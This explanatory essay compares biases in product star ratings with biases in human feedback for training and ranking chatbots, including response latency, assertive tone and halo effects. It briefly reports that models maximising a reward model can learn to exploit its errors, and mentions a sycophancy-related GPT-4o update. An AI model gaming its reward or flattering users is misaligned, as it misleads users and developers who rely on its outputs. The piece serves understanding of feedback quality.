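# What Product Review Bias Teaches About Human Feedback for AI

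## What is a rating supposed to measure?

A product rating is a score, usually from one to five stars, that a customer gives to something they bought. Shops combine the scores and show the result beside the product to help other shoppers choose. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) similarly ask people which of two chatbot answers is better, or let users mark an answer with a thumb up or down, and use these judgments to rank and train models. In both cases, many people's opinions are combined into one number, which may reflect something other than what readers assume. For example, a customer may give a kettle one star because the courier left it in the rain, and a rater may choose a wrong answer because it is longer and more confidently worded.

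The target attribute of a rating is the quality that the people collecting it want to measure, such as how well a kettle works or whether an AI's answer is correct and useful. Here, an off-target rating means one influenced by something other than that attribute. Researchers in marketing and information systems have long studied such errors in product reviews. How much of their work applies to AI depends on how similar product ratings are to ratings of AI answers, starting with how people make them.

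### How a star average is made

The simplest method is to average the stars. Amazon did this until 2015, according to GeekWire's *Amazon changes its influential formula for calculating product ratings*, then switched to a machine-learned formula that gives more weight to newer reviews, reviews that other customers found helpful and reviews from confirmed buyers. In its current guide for customers, Amazon still says the stars are more than a simple average, and that it favours recent reviews because products get better or worse over time.

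The choice of weights can change a product's average rating noticeably even when no customer has changed their mind. Ratings of 5, 5, 4 and 1 have a plain average of 3.75. If the one-star review is old and the shop counts it as half a review, the average rises to 4.14 (14.5 divided by 3.5). An average also hides the spread of opinion, which for many products is J-shaped, with many fives, some ones and few ratings in between.

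Amazon calls its stars a guide to "product quality and customer satisfaction", but these are two different things. A customer can be dissatisfied with an excellent kettle because it arrived a week late.

### Three ways people judge AI answers

The first form of AI feedback comes from paid annotators. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual arrangement, called pairwise comparison, in which an annotator talks to the model, sees two candidate answers and picks the better one. Some versions let the annotator grade the preference, for instance on a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the grade to a win or loss before training. The annotators follow detailed written instructions, and the work is expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000, with batches delivered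 weekly over about six weeks.

Developers accept this because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But the winner only has to be better than the answer it was compared with, so when both answers are wrong, one of them still wins.

The second form is voting by members of the public. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question of their own, receives answers from two models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site gives voters no instructions and turns their votes into a leaderboard.

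The third form, thumbs up or thumbs down, is the closest to a star rating because the user judges a single answer without comparing it to another. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company looks at these ratings when it tests a candidate model on a small number of users, and it also used them in training for an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. A thumbs-down does not show what went wrong, but OpenAI considers the signal often useful because it usually means that something did.

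### From comparisons to a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people are predicted to rate highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares the textbook's title, describes the standard sequence. A developer starts with a model that has already learned to predict text and fine-tunes it on good example answers. Annotators then compare pairs of answers to the same question. Their choices train a second model, the reward model, which takes a question and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how highly people would rate that answer. In the last step, the first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to read these new answers, because the annotators'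 preferences, whether they had good or bad reasons for them, now influence the first model through the reward model's scores.

To get from choices to scores, developers generally use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that turns pairwise comparisons into one strength score per competitor:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(strength A − strength B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which can serve as a probability. If A has a strength of 2 and B a strength of 1, the gap is 1, and A should win about 73% of the time. With equal strengths, A's chance is 50%, and with a gap of 2 it is 88%. Because only the gap matters, strengths of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, and a score has meaning only in relation to other scores.

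The competitors on a leaderboard are AI models, each with one strength score, while a reward model scores competing answers to the same question. Suppose a half-trained reward model gives 0.2 to the answer an annotator preferred and 0.7 to the one the annotator rejected. The formula then gives the preferred answer only a 38% chance of winning. Training raises the first score slightly and lowers the second, and repeats this across all the comparisons until the choices people made are as probable as possible under the formula.

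The reward model is only an approximation, and a language model trained to maximise its scores without limit may learn to exploit its mistakes. In the final step, developers therefore maximise the average reward minus a penalty that grows as the language model's behaviour moves away from where it started. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures this change by comparing the probabilities that the old and new versions assign to the same answers. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons. It rests on the same Bradley-Terry assumption.

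Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a collection of people's feedback on many chatbots. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources. The person preferred the second answer, which was correct but also longer, more courteous and more cautious. The label contains only the choice, so a reward model could learn from this comparison to favour truth, length or polite hedging. More data will separate these only if it includes pairs in which the correct answer is the short, blunt one, and if people then choose it.

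### How much training still relies on people

Such signals now come from AI systems as well as from people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, says that human feedback still plays a "central role" in post-training, alongside AI-generated data. Post-training is the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Company documents support the claim about human feedback. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that the company engages crowd workers for "preference selection". Google lists human-preference data among its post-training material in both its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* and its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). The summary adds that Google also trains on users' chats.

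OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists user interactions, material from vendors and experienced professionals, and synthetic data, but does not mention preference data or give the share of each source. So the leading companies still use human judgement, but outsiders cannot quantify how much. Lambert also concludes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

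Some developers train models without collecting new human labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, uses an existing reward model and takes only the questions from a well-known human preference dataset. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose reinforcement learning used no reward model. Every task in that stage had an answer that a program could check, and the developers wanted to avoid the noise that a reward model brings. This approach is possible for much of mathematics and coding, but not for writing a letter of condolence.

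Cost pushes in the same direction. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put the cost of a human comparison at about $1.30 and that of a synthetic one, in which AI writes the conversation and picks the winner, at one to two cents. They trained three small open models on each kind of data. At every budget they tested with both kinds, from $100 to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data. Human data overtook it only at $13,000, and then only on general helpfulness for two of the three models.

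Banerjee and colleagues scored the results with an LLM judge, a language model that compares answers in place of a person. In 50 test cases, the judge agreed with two human annotators on helpfulness 72% and 76% of the time, almost as often as the annotators agreed with each other (80%). But if people and LLM judges both overrate long answers, they will agree with each other and both be wrong, so these figures don't show whether either was measuring the right thing.

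### Three errors, and what more ratings can do about them

It helps to write a single rating as a sum:

rating = quality + effect of an irrelevant feature + social influence + noise

Quality here is the target attribute as this rater experienced it. The second term is the effect of something other than that attribute, such as late delivery or the length of an answer. Social influence is the effect of ratings already on display, which researchers call herding. Noise covers chance factors, such as a bad mood or a slip of the thumb, which push ratings up as often as down.

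Imagine a kettle that deserves 3.5 stars. Late delivery takes 0.6 off every rating, and a run of enthusiastic early reviews adds 0.3. Noise typically moves a rating by one star in either direction. Individual ratings then scatter around 3.2, and the noise left in their average shrinks with the square root of their number:

| Number of ratings | Typical noise left in the average | Where the average will usually fall |
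|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 2.2 to 4.2 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 3.0 to 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 3.18 to 3.22 |

With four ratings, nobody would put much trust in the average, and the true value of 3.5 lies comfortably within the range. With 10,000 the average looks exact, and it is wrong by 0.3 stars. The extra ratings have only made the mistake more convincing. (Even the square-root rule is generous, since it assumes that raters err independently, and people who copy one another do not.)

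So far, the kettle's ratings have been wrong because raters scored the wrong attribute and because other people influenced them. An unrepresentative set of raters is a separate problem that can arise even when every individual rating is sound. Setting aside late delivery and early reviews, suppose that half the buyers find the kettle worth 4.5 stars and half find it worth 2.5. The average over all buyers is still 3.5. If the happy half are twice as likely to post a rating, the published average is (4.5 + 4.5 + 2.5) / 3, or 3.83. Correcting individual reviews would not help, because the missing information is the opinions of buyers who did not post a rating.

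Errors can also cancel, so an accurate average is weak evidence that the ratings behind it are sound. If all three errors affect the same kettle, its average is 3.83 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 3.53, which is almost exactly right. If the seller then hires a better courier, the average rises to 4.13 even though the kettle hasn't changed.

Pairwise comparisons cancel out a judge's harshness, because a harsh judge marks both answers down. They cancel out an irrelevant feature only when both answers have it equally. Suppose answer B is better than answer A by 0.5 on the Bradley-Terry scale, but A is longer, and voters treat the extra length as worth 1. On quality alone, A would win 38% of the votes. With the length, it wins sigmoid(−0.5 + 1), or 62%, and collecting a million votes would not correct the error. Style control, which adds features such as length to the Bradley-Terry model, is an attempt to recover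 the 38%.

Noise also has a slightly different effect here. Liu and colleagues describe models in which each annotator has a reliability factor that multiplies the gap between two answers. If the gap is 1, the better answer wins 73% of the time with a factor of 1, but only 57% with a factor of 0.3. The better answer still comes out ahead, but careless annotators make its lead look smaller than it is, and collecting more votes from them will not correct this.

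### Why "irrelevant" depends on the purpose

The second term of the equation depends on somebody's decision about which features are irrelevant. Whether price is irrelevant, for example, depends on what the rating is supposed to measure. A buyer might give a sturdy kettle two stars because it cost too much. If the rating is supposed to measure durability, she has made an error, and the effect of price belongs in the second term. If it is supposed to measure value for money, she has done what the shop asked, and the effect belongs in the first term.

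Uber has openly decided that a driver's rating should measure the driver. According to TrustSignals' *How are review site star ratings calculated*, the app asks riders who give fewer than five stars for a reason, and Uber removes the rating from the driver's average if the reason was price or traffic. Such a complaint may be a fair judgement of the trip, but it doesn't describe the driver. A shop that wants its stars to measure both product quality and customer satisfaction can't apply a similar rule to a late parcel, because the delay affects satisfaction but not quality.

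AI developers have more targets to distinguish. When choosing reward signals, OpenAI considers several questions, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. Flattery may make users like an answer more without making it more correct. Length is harder to classify, because a student may need a full explanation while someone looking for a phone number does not. An annotator asked only which answer is "better" must decide for themselves how to weigh these targets, so two careful annotators can disagree without either making a mistake.

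The timing of a judgment also matters. Sharma and colleagues point out that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences, which may differ from what serves a user in the long run. Researchers also have to decide whose preferences count. Liu and colleagues regard choosing what to estimate as the central statistical challenge when annotators differ, ahead of fitting a more elaborate model. The goal could be to estimate the average person's preference, a particular group's, each individual's, or a compromise that works across all of them. The same vote can be an error under one of these goals and accurate data under another.

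## Why do product ratings reflect delivery, price and brand as well as quality?

Late delivery is the clearest case of something other than quality affecting a rating, since a kettle that arrives late boils water as well as one that arrives on time. Price and brand are harder to judge, because an expensive kettle from a famous company may be better in ways that no laboratory has measured.

### Late parcels and early ones

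In *Please Arrive On Time*, Nozari and Alavi (2026) analysed more than 11 million purchases by 500,000 customers of a large e-commerce platform. When a parcel arrived after the promised date, the product's rating fell by 0.4 stars on average, and by as much as 0.6 in some categories. Early parcels lowered ratings too, by 0.2 stars on average and by up to 0.5. Customers were also more likely to post a rating when a delivery was early or late than when it was on time.

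The drop in ratings for early parcels surprised the two researchers. According to their employer, the University of Iowa's Tippie College of Business (2026), they suggest that customers use the wait to persuade themselves that they were right to buy, and that an early parcel arrives before they have finished. As an exception, experienced customers rated food and drink slightly higher when it came early. This fits the researchers' idea, because people who have bought the same coffee many times have little left to justify. But the explanation is less well supported than the drop itself, since early food may also be fresher, and an early parcel of any kind may arrive when nobody is home.

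A simple comparison of late and punctual orders could mislead. Bulky furniture, for instance, might arrive late more often and also get lower ratings when it is on time. Researchers often deal with this by matching each late order to a similar punctual one, but Nozari and Alavi found matching difficult because the groups were so unbalanced. They used a machine-learning method, the R-learner, which works in two stages. It first uses the recorded facts about an order, such as the type of product, to predict both its rating and its chance of being late. It then relates the errors in the two predictions to each other:

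actual rating − predicted rating = effect of lateness × (late − predicted chance of lateness) + noise

Lateness is 1 for a late order and 0 for a punctual one. Suppose 10% of a certain kind of order arrive late, and the punctual ones average 4.3 stars and the late ones 3.9. The predicted lateness for this kind of order is then 0.1, and the predicted rating is 4.26. A typical late order is 0.9 above the predicted lateness and 0.36 below the predicted rating, which gives an effect of −0.36 / 0.9, or −0.4 stars. A typical punctual order gives the same answer, because it is 0.1 below the predicted lateness and 0.04 above the predicted rating. The method can estimate this effect separately for different kinds of orders, so it can produce a figure for each category.

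The method gives a reliable answer only if the recorded facts cover everything that influences both the delivery and the rating, and if each kind of order has some chance of arriving late and some chance of arriving on time. For example, a careless seller may post parcels late and also pack them badly. If nothing in the data reflects that carelessness, the method will attribute low ratings caused by broken goods to the delay. Early parcels also lose stars, which offers some reassurance because carelessness can hardly explain that result.

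Delivery also affects which customers post ratings. If a delay prompts grumpy customers who would otherwise have stayed silent to post, the average for late orders drops even though nobody has changed their score. Part of the 0.4 could come from this change in who posts, and controlling for facts about the order does not necessarily remove it.

### How a delay counts twice

In this example, the whole 0.4 is assumed to be a change in people's scores. Two kettles are equally good, and each would earn 4.5 stars if every parcel came on time. Seller A delivers 5% of its orders late and seller B 40%. Nozari and Alavi found that buyers whose orders arrive late are more likely to rate. The second row of the table is based on an invented figure, that they are twice as likely to do so.

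| Who posts a rating | Kettle A (5% late) | Kettle B (40% late) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All buyers equally likely | 4.48 | 4.34 | 0.14 |
| Late buyers twice as likely | 4.46 | 4.27 | 0.19 |

In the first row, late delivery lowers kettle B's average rating by 0.16 stars (40% of 0.4) and kettle A's by 0.02. In the second row, the 40 out of every 100 kettle B buyers whose delivery was late post as many ratings as 80 buyers with on-time delivery would, so they supply 80 of every 140 ratings, or 57%. For kettle A, buyers with late delivery supply 10 of every 105. The gap between the kettles' average ratings widens by about a third, although each buyer gives the same score as before.

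The two errors multiply here. If late buyers scored the kettle the same as other buyers did, both kettles would stay at 4.5 however many late buyers posted. Persuading all buyers to rate would only narrow the gap to 0.14. A shop that shows one decimal place would print 4.5 and 4.3 in both rows, so a shopper could not tell whether selection had affected the ratings.

Seller B can't avoid this loss by promising later dates either. Suppose it adds a few days to every promised delivery time, so that 10% of orders arrive late, 30% on time and 60% early. Late orders now lower its average rating by 0.04 stars and early orders lower it by 0.12, for a total of 0.16, the same loss as before.

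The college's announcement recommends compensating customers for a late delivery, such as with a gift card or a discount on their next purchase. This may repair the rating, but it adds another influence that has nothing to do with the kettle. A more direct remedy is to ask about delivery separately. The Chinese marketplace Tmall has logistics ratings, and Airbnb asks guests for separate scores on aspects of their stay such as location and value for money. Experiments are needed to find out whether a separate question makes the overall score more accurate.

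### Ratings beside laboratory scores

To test how well star ratings track quality, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't come from buyers. *Navigating by the Stars* (De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) compared average user ratings for 1,272 products in 120 categories with scores from Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products. The categories were "vertically differentiated", meaning that buyers broadly agree on what makes one product better than another. Everyone wants an air filter to remove more dust, for example, whereas people disagree about which novel is best.

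Amazon ratings only weakly predicted test scores. Given two products, the one with the higher rating did better in the tests 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, according to the University of Colorado's announcement, *Consumers' trust in online user ratings misplaced, study says* (2016). If ratings and test scores both followed a bell curve, the chance of agreement would be 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is their correlation. A 57% chance then corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, so ratings would account for roughly 5% of the variation in test scores.

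Some of this mismatch is noise. De Langhe and colleagues found that many averages rested on too few ratings to be informative, and that shoppers trusted them just as much as averages based on plenty. Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026), in *Beyond the Stars*, give the standard formula for how far a rational shopper should trust an average:

weight on the average = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ is the spread of true quality across products, σ is the spread of individual ratings for one product and n is the number of ratings. The rest of the weight goes to what the shopper expected beforehand. Suppose kettles typically earn 4.3 stars, with a τ of 0.3 and a σ of 1, and a new kettle averages 4.8. With 10 ratings, that average gets 47% of the weight, and the best estimate of its quality is about 4.5. With 200 ratings, the average gets 95% of the weight, and the estimate is just under 4.8.

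More ratings would reduce that kind of error, but they would not change the fact that, among products with equal Consumer Reports scores, the more expensive ones and those from premium brands had higher ratings. An earlier summary of the project, also titled *Navigating by the Stars*, attributes this to the influence of price and brand on consumers as they rate. That would be a form of halo effect, in which an overall impression affects the scores for particular attributes. But the comparison is between different products, so expensive or well-known ones may have strengths that the laboratory didn't score.

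### Does a higher price raise ratings or lower them?

*A rater-reader inconsistency* (Hsee, Zeng and Hsee, November 2025) reported the opposite effect of price, with raters judging higher-priced products more harshly. The paper covers six studies with everyday items such as power banks, home-theatre projectors and maps. According to CU Boulder's *You're probably misreading online reviews. Here's why*, one group rated products they had used, and a second group, acting as prospective buyers, interpreted the ratings. The readers didn't allow for the effect of price on the ratings, so they underestimated the quality of expensive items and sometimes concluded that the cheaper product was better. Zeng, who teaches at Colorado's business school, says that people who pay more expect more.

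The strongest evidence that price affects ratings comes from following the same product as its price changes. Carnehl, Schaefer and colleagues (2022) did this in *Value for Money and Selection*, using Airbnb listings in Paris in 2017. They matched booking prices to ratings and compared each apartment with itself, so a permanent advantage such as a fine view could not explain the result. Higher prices generally went with lower ratings. The relationship was especially clear in the value-for-money score and disappeared in the location score. But hosts with low ratings tend to combine lower prices with more effort, so a warmer welcome may account for some of the improvement after a price cut.

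Carnehl and colleagues explain why a price rise could also have the reverse effect. It makes the apartment worse value, which lowers ratings, but it also drives away the least enthusiastic guests, which raises them. In their model, each traveller has a taste for the apartment somewhere between 0 and 1, with all values equally common, and everyone above a cutoff books. Suppose the cutoff is 0.4, so the average guest has a taste of 0.7. Raising the price by 0.2 moves the cutoff to 0.6 and the average to 0.8. The average taste rises by half as much as the price, and the rating therefore falls only if

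star penalty per unit of price > 1/2 × star bonus per unit of taste

Raising a price lowers ratings directly, but it can also raise them because the people who still buy tend to like the product more. Suppose a price rise of 0.2 units increases buyers' average taste for the product by 0.1 units, and each unit of taste adds one star. If each unit of price removes 0.8 stars, the rating falls by 0.06 stars. If each unit of price removes only 0.3 stars, the rating rises by 0.04. In Paris, the direct effect of price was stronger. The change in who buys can matter more elsewhere. Carnehl and colleagues cite work by Zegners on a self-publishing site, where free books attracted more ratings but worse ones, apparently because people will download a free book that they don't much want to read. Carnehl, Stenzel and Schmidt's *Pricing for the Stars* includes both effects in a general model, in which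 a higher price can either raise or lower ratings.

The two Colorado findings can therefore both be right. Suppose that raising a projector's price by $100 lowers its rating by 0.1 stars, but that projectors costing $100 more tend to have quieter fans and clearer menus, which add 0.2 stars and weren't covered by the laboratory tests. Among projectors with equal test scores, those costing $100 more would then rate 0.1 stars higher, even though the higher price itself lowers ratings. The same pattern could arise if more expensive projectors attract keener buyers. This explanation is inferred from the study designs, and a direct test would track the ratings of the products in the 2016 data as their prices changed.

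Zeng's explanation is at least more plausible than the idea that a high price makes a product seem better in use. *Pricey therefore good?* (Kurz et al., 2023) tested that idea in six studies with 2,842 participants. Higher prices raised people's expectations in every study, but had no consistent effect on how good people thought the product was or how much they liked it after trying it. If a high price raises expectations without changing the experience, buyers are likely to be disappointed, as Zeng suggests.

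*Why Do Product Prices Affect Review Ratings?*, a study of Japanese hotel bookings, also suggests that price affects ratings through guests' expectations. Price had a larger effect when guests were less certain how good the hotel would be, and getting a bargain was not in itself a main reason for a higher rating. These findings do not fit easily with Zeng's statement that a rating is about "the quality-to-price ratio", since a discount improves that ratio just as much at a hotel whose quality everyone knows. Both explanations imply that more expensive products will get lower ratings, but they require different corrections. To remove the influence of price, a site would need to know what guests had expected as well as what they had paid.

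The Colorado researchers also disagree about what readers believe. According to the earlier summary of the 2016 project, consumers think ratings reflect quality minus price, but Hsee and colleagues found that readers forget about price. One possible reason is that asking people how price and ratings are related reminds them of the connection. In the 2025 studies, readers interpreted ratings better when they consciously considered the effect of price.

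These mistakes matter because ratings remain after prices change. Zeng points out that when an expensive item goes on sale, it still has the harsh ratings of people who paid full price. Sellers can exploit this by charging less at first. In the Paris data, new hosts who started with a discount of five euros a night, or 7%, later earned about 68 euros a month more than hosts who didn't, a gain of 3%. *Harvesting Ratings* models a low-quality newcomer who charges little at first, collects good ratings for value, and benefits when later shoppers mistake them for evidence of quality.

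The evidence on brand is weaker than the evidence on price. Researchers can follow one apartment as its price changes, but a product rarely changes its brand and nothing else. The 2016 brand result therefore relies on comparing different products, which may also differ in other ways that affect their ratings.

### Must a rating agree with a laboratory?

The *Journal of Consumer Research* published three critical commentaries on the 2016 paper. In one, *Imperfect Progress*, the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson argued that the paper overstated its conclusions and that user reviews often greatly improve people's ability to estimate quality. He noted that only a small minority of consumers use Consumer Reports. Without star ratings, then, most shoppers would probably rely on advertisements or familiar names, and even a weak signal of quality may be better than those.

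De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein also summarise the other objections in their reply, *Star wars* (2016). Simonson asked whether objective performance matters at all. Russell Winer and Peter Fader thought the results were neither insightful nor important, which the researchers attributed to a misunderstanding of their goals. Robert Kozinets observed that the work covered only a small part of what consumers experience, and the researchers agreed.

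Simonson's question is the hardest to dismiss because buyers use a product at home for months and may care about its looks, its noise or the pleasure of owning a good brand. If star ratings are supposed to measure satisfaction, they should reflect all of these, and a low correlation with test scores is no sign of error. The higher ratings of premium brands could even be accurate, since people may enjoy those products more.

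Daily use is a better test of some products than of others. It is a reasonable test of a kettle, but the 2016 data included child car seats, bicycle helmets, smoke alarms and blood pressure monitors. The owner of a smoke alarm can judge whether it was easy to install and whether it goes off during cooking, but she will probably never learn how it performs in a fire. Her satisfaction may be real and still give almost no information about how well the alarm detects fires. A person who rates an AI's legal advice without being able to check it has the same problem.

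De Langhe and colleagues also found that shoppers judging quality gave the average rating much more weight than other cues such as price. The satisfaction argument doesn't address this finding. If stars measure satisfaction, a parent who takes them as evidence of crash protection is making a mistake, even if the ratings are sincere.

Resale prices provide a check that does not depend on which tests a laboratory chooses. Reliable products should hold their value better, so if ratings reflected reliability, highly rated products should sell for more second-hand. De Langhe and colleagues found that ratings did not predict resale prices. This weakens the suggestion that Consumer Reports was merely testing the wrong things, although fashion also affects second-hand prices. *Should We Reach for the Stars?* (Köcher and Köcher, 2018) later replicated the weak match between ratings and test scores.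 That finding is therefore fairly secure, and the dispute is mostly about how to interpret it.

### When buyers want different things

Kozinets's point about the narrow slice leads to a deeper problem, which is that some items have no single true score for an average rating to match. De Langhe and colleagues deliberately chose categories in which buyers agree about quality. But two people can rate the same novel, restaurant or perfume honestly and accurately and still be four stars apart.

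Bohren and colleagues tested how useful ratings are in each situation. They recruited people under 30 and over 50 online and let them choose one of two paid quizzes on popular culture or take a safe payment. Participants earned more if they did well, so the better quiz for each person was the one on which they would earn more. In one version, the same quiz was easier for both age groups, while in the other, each group did better on a different quiz. Some participants chose without seeing any ratings. The rest were divided into 14 separate markets of 30 people for each version, where they chose one after another and saw the average stars and number of ratings left by earlier participants.

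When one quiz was better for everyone, ratings raised earnings, mainly by helping people pick that quiz. When the better quiz depended on age group, ratings left average earnings unchanged. The raters' behavior does not explain this result, because 97% of participants rated the quiz they had taken and their scores closely followed what they had earned. The average rating gave no overall benefit even though most of the errors that affect ratings in ordinary shops were absent.

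Suppose younger people would give quiz X five stars and quiz Y two, and older people the reverse. If equal numbers of each group rate them, both quizzes average 3.5, which helps nobody choose. If two of the first three raters of each quiz happen to be young, X shows 4.0 and Y shows 3.0, and the ratings steer older newcomers to the quiz they would like less. Bohren and colleagues found that in markets where the ratings favoured one quiz, the age group suited to it earned more relative to the other group.

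Showing each age group only its own ratings raised average earnings, but withholding the stars until a quiz had five ratings did not. This was an easy case for filtering because the researchers had picked quizzes on which age divides people. A shop doesn't know in advance which characteristic separates the customers who will love a perfume from those who will return it.

Bohren and colleagues also tried replacing the stars with a personal recommendation based on a participant's age, gender, confidence and attitude to risk. Average earnings rose about as much as they had with filtering. But among participants who took the right quiz for their age group, those who had followed their peers' ratings earned more than those who had received a recommendation. The researchers suspect that the recommendation algorithm was at a disadvantage because it was trained only on people who had chosen to take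 each quiz, so it had no data on how the others would have done.

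## Which irrelevant features sway people who judge AI answers?

Just as late delivery affects a product's star rating, a chatbot's response time could affect how people vote on its answer. So could the answer's length, layout, tone and references, which readers notice before they check any facts. To show that one of these features affects votes, researchers must either change it while keeping the rest of the answer the same, or use a measure of quality that doesn't come from the raters. They have come closer to doing this for response time and confident wording than for length and citations.

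### Do people reward a slow answer?

The data company Scale AI runs a leaderboard, SEAL Showdown, inside its chat application. The application occasionally offers users two answers to their latest message, one from the model they were already talking to and one from a rival, without revealing which is which. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), slower answers tended to win more votes, even after the company adjusted for length and formatting. The company guesses that users subconsciously take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thinking, but warns that something it did not measure could explain the pattern.

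Question difficulty could distort estimates of how delay affects votes. Some models reason at length before they answer, which makes them slow. Scale AI found that the "thinking" versions of Claude beat the ordinary versions on hard questions but had little advantage on easier ones. The Bradley-Terry model misses this difference because it gives each AI model a single strength for all questions. If a hard question makes a thinking model both slower and more likely to win, the analysis could attribute its wins to the delay instead of to better reasoning.

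An experiment can avoid this problem by setting the delay at random. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, gave 240 people writing or advice tasks and an assistant based on GPT-4o. Each person waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of every answer, and the text then appeared at the same speed for everyone. On a seven-point scale, thoughtfulness ratings rose from 5.76 after 2-second waits to 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. Usefulness ratings rose from 6.19 to 6.44 between 2 and 9 seconds, but did not rise further at 20. The delay had no detectable effect on trust or clarity. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 described it as the AI thinking or processing, as Scale AI had guessed, while others suspected a technical fault.

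These effects are small, and each participant experienced only one length of wait, so nobody had to choose between a fast answer and a slow one. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, found a much larger effect in real votes by studying a cost-saving feature of compar:IA, a chatbot arena run by the French government. From March 2026 the site stored recent answers. When a visitor's opening question matched one that a model had already answered, the software randomly either asked the model for a fresh answer or replayed a stored one. Visitors watched fresh answers appear as the model wrote them, typically over about four seconds. The programmers meant replays to look similar, but a software flaw cut the pauses short, and half of the replays appeared in full within 0.3 seconds.

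In the 474 votes that picked a winner between a replay and a fresh answer, the replay won 22% of the time. Among the 265 texts that received such votes in both forms, the same text won 57% of its votes when people watched it unfold and 29% when it appeared at once. That is a drop of about 1.2 on the Bradley-Terry scale, where a gap of 1 gives the stronger competitor 73% of the votes. Voters also explained their choices as if the content had changed. They were 23 percentage points less likely to call the replayed text complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect.

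Differences in wording can't explain this result, so it is unusually good evidence of an off-target rating. It comes from a narrow set of questions, though. The ten most common ones accounted for 62% of the answers in the lottery, and many were as simple as asking for the capital of France. Still, the penalty was larger for long answers (48 points) than for short ones (19 points), so it isn't limited to one-line replies. Replays also received fewer thumbs up even when both answers were replays, so the penalty doesn't depend entirely on the contrast with a neighbouring answer that is still moving.

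Chen and colleagues then looked at ordinary answers, displayed as the model wrote them, that had slowed down because the model's provider was busy. Across 324,029 conversations, slower answers had no detectable advantage, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points each time the wait doubled. This counts against Scale AI's guess, at least for time that a model spends writing. It does not contradict the experiment with 2-second and 20-second waits, because compar:IA shows neither answer until both models have begun, so voters there cannot reward a model for starting later.

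People may give credit for work they can see, which would explain all of this. Chen and colleagues connect their result to the labour illusion, which Buell and Norton described in 2011 after finding that people valued a travel website more when they could watch it searching. Another possibility is that text is easier to follow when it appears at about reading speed. We can't tell from the votes which explanation is right.

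People therefore treat a late parcel differently from a slow answer. Nozari and Alavi found that late delivery lowered a product's rating by 0.4 stars, even though the delay reveals nothing about the product's quality. Unlike a parcel, an answer has no promised arrival time, and the wait can look like part of the work. Chatbot users do mind waiting, but they show it by asking fewer questions, whereas buyers with late parcels are more likely to post a rating. On compar:IA, visitors asked a second question in 22% of conversations, and each doubling of the wait lowered that chance by 1.3 percentage points. A vote between two equally slow answers doesn't reflect users' annoyance at the wait.

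### Does confident wording hide mistakes?

A reader who can't easily check a fact may judge it by how confidently the writer states it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* by adding hidden instructions to the prompts of five language models, one for authoritative, persuasive answers and another for cautious, uncertain ones. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves.

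| Tone of the answers | Share with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | Share with a factual error, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found more errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, while the crowdworkers found fewer. Crowdworkers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate in assertive ones. A developer who relied on the crowdworkers would have concluded that the least accurate style was the most accurate.

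Besides changing the tone, the hidden instruction tended to make cautious answers shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong, and the models refused to answer more often (the table leaves refusals out). The evidence therefore comes from comparing the crowdworkers' figures with the researchers' own checks, since the crowdworkers' figures alone would prove little. The researchers checked only 300 answers across five styles, or about 60 per style, so the 24.6% represents only about 14 mistakes. They also acknowledge that their labels were not strictly unbiased. The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is uncertain, and the error rates are for 2023 models.

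Of the other two styles, one used simple words and the other used technical ones. Crowdworkers reported errors at roughly a fifth of the researchers' rate in both. So difficult vocabulary, unlike confidence, did not make them miss more mistakes.

Hosking and colleagues also found a halo effect. They sometimes showed annotators an answer the same model had written for a different question. Such an answer deserves low marks for relevance, but being off topic doesn't make its facts less true. Annotators still marked it as containing more factual errors and contradictions. They seem to have decided that the answer was bad and then found faults to match, much as a buyer angry about a delivery might decide that the kettle looks poorly made.

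A separate group scored the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5, by whatever criteria they liked. These scores fell sharply when an answer refused a reasonable request and much less when it contained a factual error. They also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), but we can't tell from this correlation whether a confident tone raised the scores or good answers sounded more confident.

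### How much do length and formatting matter?

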